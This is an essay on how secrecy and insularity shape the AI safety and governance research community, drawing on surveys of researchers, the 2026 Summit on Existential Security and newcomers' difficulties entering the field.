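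### What governance researchers assumed

Someone once gave Wei Dai access to a sample of private Google Docs on AI governance. Their writers all seemed to assume that, with a reasonable investment in technical safety, developers could make AGI that was both safe and competitive with less careful rivals' systems. On that assumption, the main job of governance is to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which developers neglect safety to get ahead. Technical researchers, however, were publicly discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough. In that case, countries would at some point have to stop, limit or slow AI development together, which is much harder to arrange.

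Dai thought the sample was small but at least somewhat representative, and asked LessWrong users whether the impression was right. One replied that it matched their experience of governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work, except for Nick Bostrom. Another agreed. A third suggested convincing researchers at the leading organisations that safe, competitive AI was impossible, then asking them to tell their governance colleagues.

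Dai doubted that this would work, because people with such fears did not always voice them. At least one person Dai knew had left a safety organisation partly because the problem had come to seem too hard. Another had admitted privately that they had little idea how their research would lead to safe, competitive AI, but apparently hadn't said so publicly. Someone else in the discussion had a very different impression, but dropped the matter because they thought it couldn't be settled without talking about particular people. Dai proposed a private forum where researchers could discuss such doubts more frankly.

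The governance researchers may also have known about the doubts and disagreed with them. One participant, whose view was somewhere between Dai's and a typical governance researcher's, put the chance of extreme global cooperation at about 5%. They wanted more people to work on it, but were happy for a good share of governance researchers to pursue more likely measures and build their credibility.

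Secrecy made the gap harder to close, because technical researchers couldn't challenge an assumption in documents they had never seen. But it can't fully explain the gap, because governance researchers could read the public technical debate.

A later survey provides a rough check. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger, 2021). The respondents estimated the chance that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been, for either of two reasons. These are the median answers of the 26 who said they had done a lot of technical safety research and the 10 who said the same of governance or strategy, leaving out the two who had done both.

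| Reason the future turns out drastically worse | Technical researchers | Governance and strategy researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does too little technical safety research | 22.5% | 12% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 35% | 16.5% |

The technical researchers were more worried, as Dai's account would predict. On the first question, their median is still 20% without the four who gave MIRI as their affiliation, so MIRI's unusually pessimistic staff don't explain the difference. The technical researchers' answers to that question ranged from 2% to 96%, and the governance researchers' answers also varied widely. But ten governance researchers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the survey didn't ask what safety would cost, which was the assumption that had worried Dai.

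### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, runs an invitation-only Summit on Existential Security for people working on threats to humanity's survival. One reader searched online for the 2026 Summit by name and found only a post about a survey of its guests.

The organisers collected the answers in February 2026, before the event, and published those of the 59 people who consented. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and some much more pessimistic respondents raised the mean to 34%. The median respondent also saw an even chance that by 2033 there would be AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

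The survey also asked which areas should get more or less of the field's resources. Respondents agreed most strongly on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

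Guests had also written memos for one another on a private platform, where they could vote for the ones they liked. The organisers published a summary of the main themes. Many guests thought the field was short of talented people rather than money, and that aligned AI could still be dangerous if it helped a few people hold on to power. They disagreed about how well alignment was going, and about whether using AI to do alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

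Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organisers had partly produced the agreement they reported. They had invited people who largely shared one set of views. The organisers' reading list included several widely read memos by high-status members of that group, arguing for more work on human takeover. They then polled the guests and presented the results as the opinion of "leaders and key thinkers". Kulveit guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

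He also found the question about resources confusing. Someone who wants the whole field to grow may ask for more of everything, while someone who assumes a fixed budget has to cut one area to expand another. The slight lean against work on misaligned AI might mean only that some respondents assumed a fixed budget.

One of the organisers accepted that the guest list favoured certain views, and considered this fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser also acknowledged that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised human takeover. Some people had answered the survey after reading those memos, but the organiser thought many guests had probably answered before reading any, though they didn't have the full data. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at the beginning, and soon began ranking memos by guests' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned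 AI did well in the voting, better than some the organisers had recommended.

If the organisers know when each person answered, they could check whether the reading list influenced the answers. If guests who answered before the memos went up were as keen on work against human takeover as those who answered later, the list can't have had much influence. This check would not address the objection about the guest list. Even if the respondents perfectly represented 30% of the field, the share of the whole field that wanted more work on human takeover could be anywhere from 22% to 92%, depending on the views of the other 70%.

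Another commenter listed five groups with distinct views that the guest list might have neglected: MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and Anthropic. A guest replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus.

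### Getting into the conversation

People who aren't senior enough for a summit can still learn a lot from shared drafts, but being invited to read them usually takes a reputation earned in public. A newcomer who is invited may share Dai's fear that a foolish remark will end the invitations. If she thinks a comment has a 5% chance of looking foolish, and that a foolish comment would lose her the next 20 drafts, she expects to lose one draft for each comment she makes. An established reader whose friends would forgive the same mistake loses nothing, so authors may hear least from the readers with the freshest view.

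Some public forums have barriers too. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn significant trust from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of excellent work on LessWrong. According to the moderators, doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. Employers also find it easier to hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger needs vetting, but "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier".

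People without these connections are often told to find a useful project and start work. *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* is a first-person account from 2026 by someone who took this advice. The author had a background in policy and international relations, read the project descriptions of research fellowships and wrote to the researchers behind them, who were generous with their time. The author then chose a question about AI and biosecurity from a list of open questions, scoped a study and mapped the relevant regulations, while continuing to consult experts. After all this, the author learned that someone at another organisation was already working on almost the same topic. That work wasn't public, and none of the experts had known about it.

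Public lists of projects can make this problem worse. A six-month-old list may include questions that somebody has since answered, and because many newcomers use the same few lists, several may start on the same question at once. The author suggested that anyone who takes a project should add a dated comment to the list, so later readers can ask whether the work is continuing. A commenter proposed treating a project as abandoned if its owner gave no update for three weeks. The author also wanted fellowships to introduce rejected applicants to each other so they could form teams.

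Aaron Scher, who was reading applications for AI governance jobs at the time, was less troubled by the overlap. He thought most academic fields coordinate less between organisations than AI governance does, and that separate teams often improve the answer by approaching a question differently. In his view, similar work by someone else would not count much against an applicant who had done an honest and original job. The author replied that this didn't help someone who had done only the preparation, because continuing would have meant pretending the other study didn't exist and would have added little.

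A salaried researcher may hear about competing work from a colleague before she starts a project, and if she doesn't, she may lose some preparation but is still paid. An independent newcomer who duplicates someone else's work has been living on her savings and has nothing to show an employer, so duplication that barely slows the field can still drive her out of it.

### A close-knit field

Transformer argues that AI safety has cut itself off from outsiders in ways that go well beyond private documents. Researchers work in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many share houses, friends and partners. A small circle of donors pays for much of the research. Coefficient Giving, also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The essay warns that people in such a small world may mistake groupthink for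 truth, and that a few ideas can dominate everyone's priorities.

One example is the surge of interest in interpretability, which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called misguided and blamed on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and allied funders. The essay also quotes researchers who feared that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. Most of the papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon and might read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

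In a 2024 ethnography summarised by Navaie, Ahmed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from inside the community. They found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and shared jargon may produce an intellectual monoculture.

A small group that had worked almost alone for a decade was bound to become close, and that closeness also has benefits. People who know one another can exchange results in a day. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Outside critics can read a preprint within hours, so speed is a good reason to skip a journal but not to ignore them.

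A field can also be insular even when all its work is public. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 publicly available conference papers on AI safety, which stresses control of powerful systems, and AI ethics, which stresses fairness and present harms. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, far more than chance would produce, and that 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two communities. In the expert interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the main barrier was finding the right knowledge and people, not disagreement about what matters.

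### Secrecy or ordinary difficulty?

Every field is hard to learn from outside, so a newcomer's mistakes don't show that secrecy caused them. Outsiders often don't know even the ideas that are public, which suggests that secrecy isn't the main cause. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Researchers have discussed it openly for well over a decade. Insiders neglect public work too. Some researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing published methods.

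Unwritten knowledge is also common in fields with little to hide. According to *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), physicists who build particle detectors leave much of what they learn from failures and calibration problems unpublished, so newcomers trust the published projections too much. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) observes that a social scientist can't learn from the literature whether leading scholars consider an approach interesting or tired. People learn this from years of conference conversations and rejected papers. AI safety may keep more of its knowledge private than these fields do, but nobody has measured the difference.

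Insiders can misjudge their colleagues' views despite having private access. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers, who gave their own opinions and then predicted the community's. They wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years, and that colleagues saw alignment research and work on more powerful AI as incompatible. But they predicted very well which research directions their colleagues thought promising.

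Bensinger made a similar mistake. In 2017, after talking to a researcher from another organisation, he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In his 2021 survey, only 11 of the 19 researchers who named one of those organisations answered above 10% on the closest question. He pointed out that opinions may have shifted since his prediction. Many people also didn't reply to the survey.

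Insiders may have judged research directions well because papers, grants and job adverts show what people are working on, while no similar record shows what most people privately expect. If so, unspoken opinion would be part of the problem. But researchers with the most alarming forecasts may also write the most about them, which would make researchers as a whole seem more alarmed than they are, even if every document were public.

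Secrecy is clearly to blame in a few cases. The person who wrote the governance account couldn't have learned about the competing study by reading, and technical researchers couldn't have found the assumption Dai noticed, because it was in private documents. Each case comes from one person's experience, so they don't show how often secrecy causes such problems.

An experiment could separate the two causes. A fellowship with 60 newcomers could give half of them a collection of private memos and draft comments, with the writers' permission, and the other half public texts that take as long to read. Both groups would then predict the results of an anonymous survey of researchers, identify which projects on a list had been abandoned, and state the best objection to several well-known proposals. If the first group did much better, that would suggest newcomers miss something important when this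 material stays private. If both did equally badly, newcomers would probably gain more from a good textbook or a mentor. If individual prediction errors had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points between the groups' average errors.

### What people have tried

Organisers have made some closed meetings easier to understand from outside. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) announced that an earlier Summit would have about 160 guests and explained how CEA had chosen them. A committee of eight advisers picked some, and the organisers asked about 25 people to recommend others who were less well known. CEA's evaluations of similar events had found that less connected guests often gained the most. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, about another closed event,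 went further and named some of the 43 people who planned to attend.

Outsiders learned from the summary of the 2026 Summit's memos which questions the guests disagreed about, and they could hardly have learned this otherwise. But they can't use a summary to check the arguments or see who made them. The organisers could also ask the people who wrote the most popular memos to publish them, along with the best objection each received.

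Shared drafts lack an easy way to publish the comments with the finished article. Raemon said in 2019 that the LessWrong team was looking into ways to connect private drafting with later publication, but that this would be a lot of work. Someone in the same discussion suggested letting people comment anonymously or show their comments only to the author. That would make it safer for a newcomer to speak, although she couldn't earn her next invitation with an anonymous comment.

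Others have polled the field in public. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, found that people had "very different intuitions" about where alignment researchers stood. It put a series of statements to a panel of 14 named researchers and then to readers of a public forum, who cast 1,444 votes. The two groups sometimes leaned in opposite directions. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 on whether extra work on risks of extreme suffering mattered more than extra work on existential risk, while the forum readers averaged −1.2.

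A reader soon pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, and that at least two others focused on suffering, so the panel was a poor sample of alignment researchers. CaML accepted the criticism, which the reader could make because the panellists' names were public. The 2026 Summit's organisers did not name their guests, so an outsider who wondered whether Kulveit was right had no list to check. The organisers could have published the number of guests from each kind of organisation without identifying anyone.
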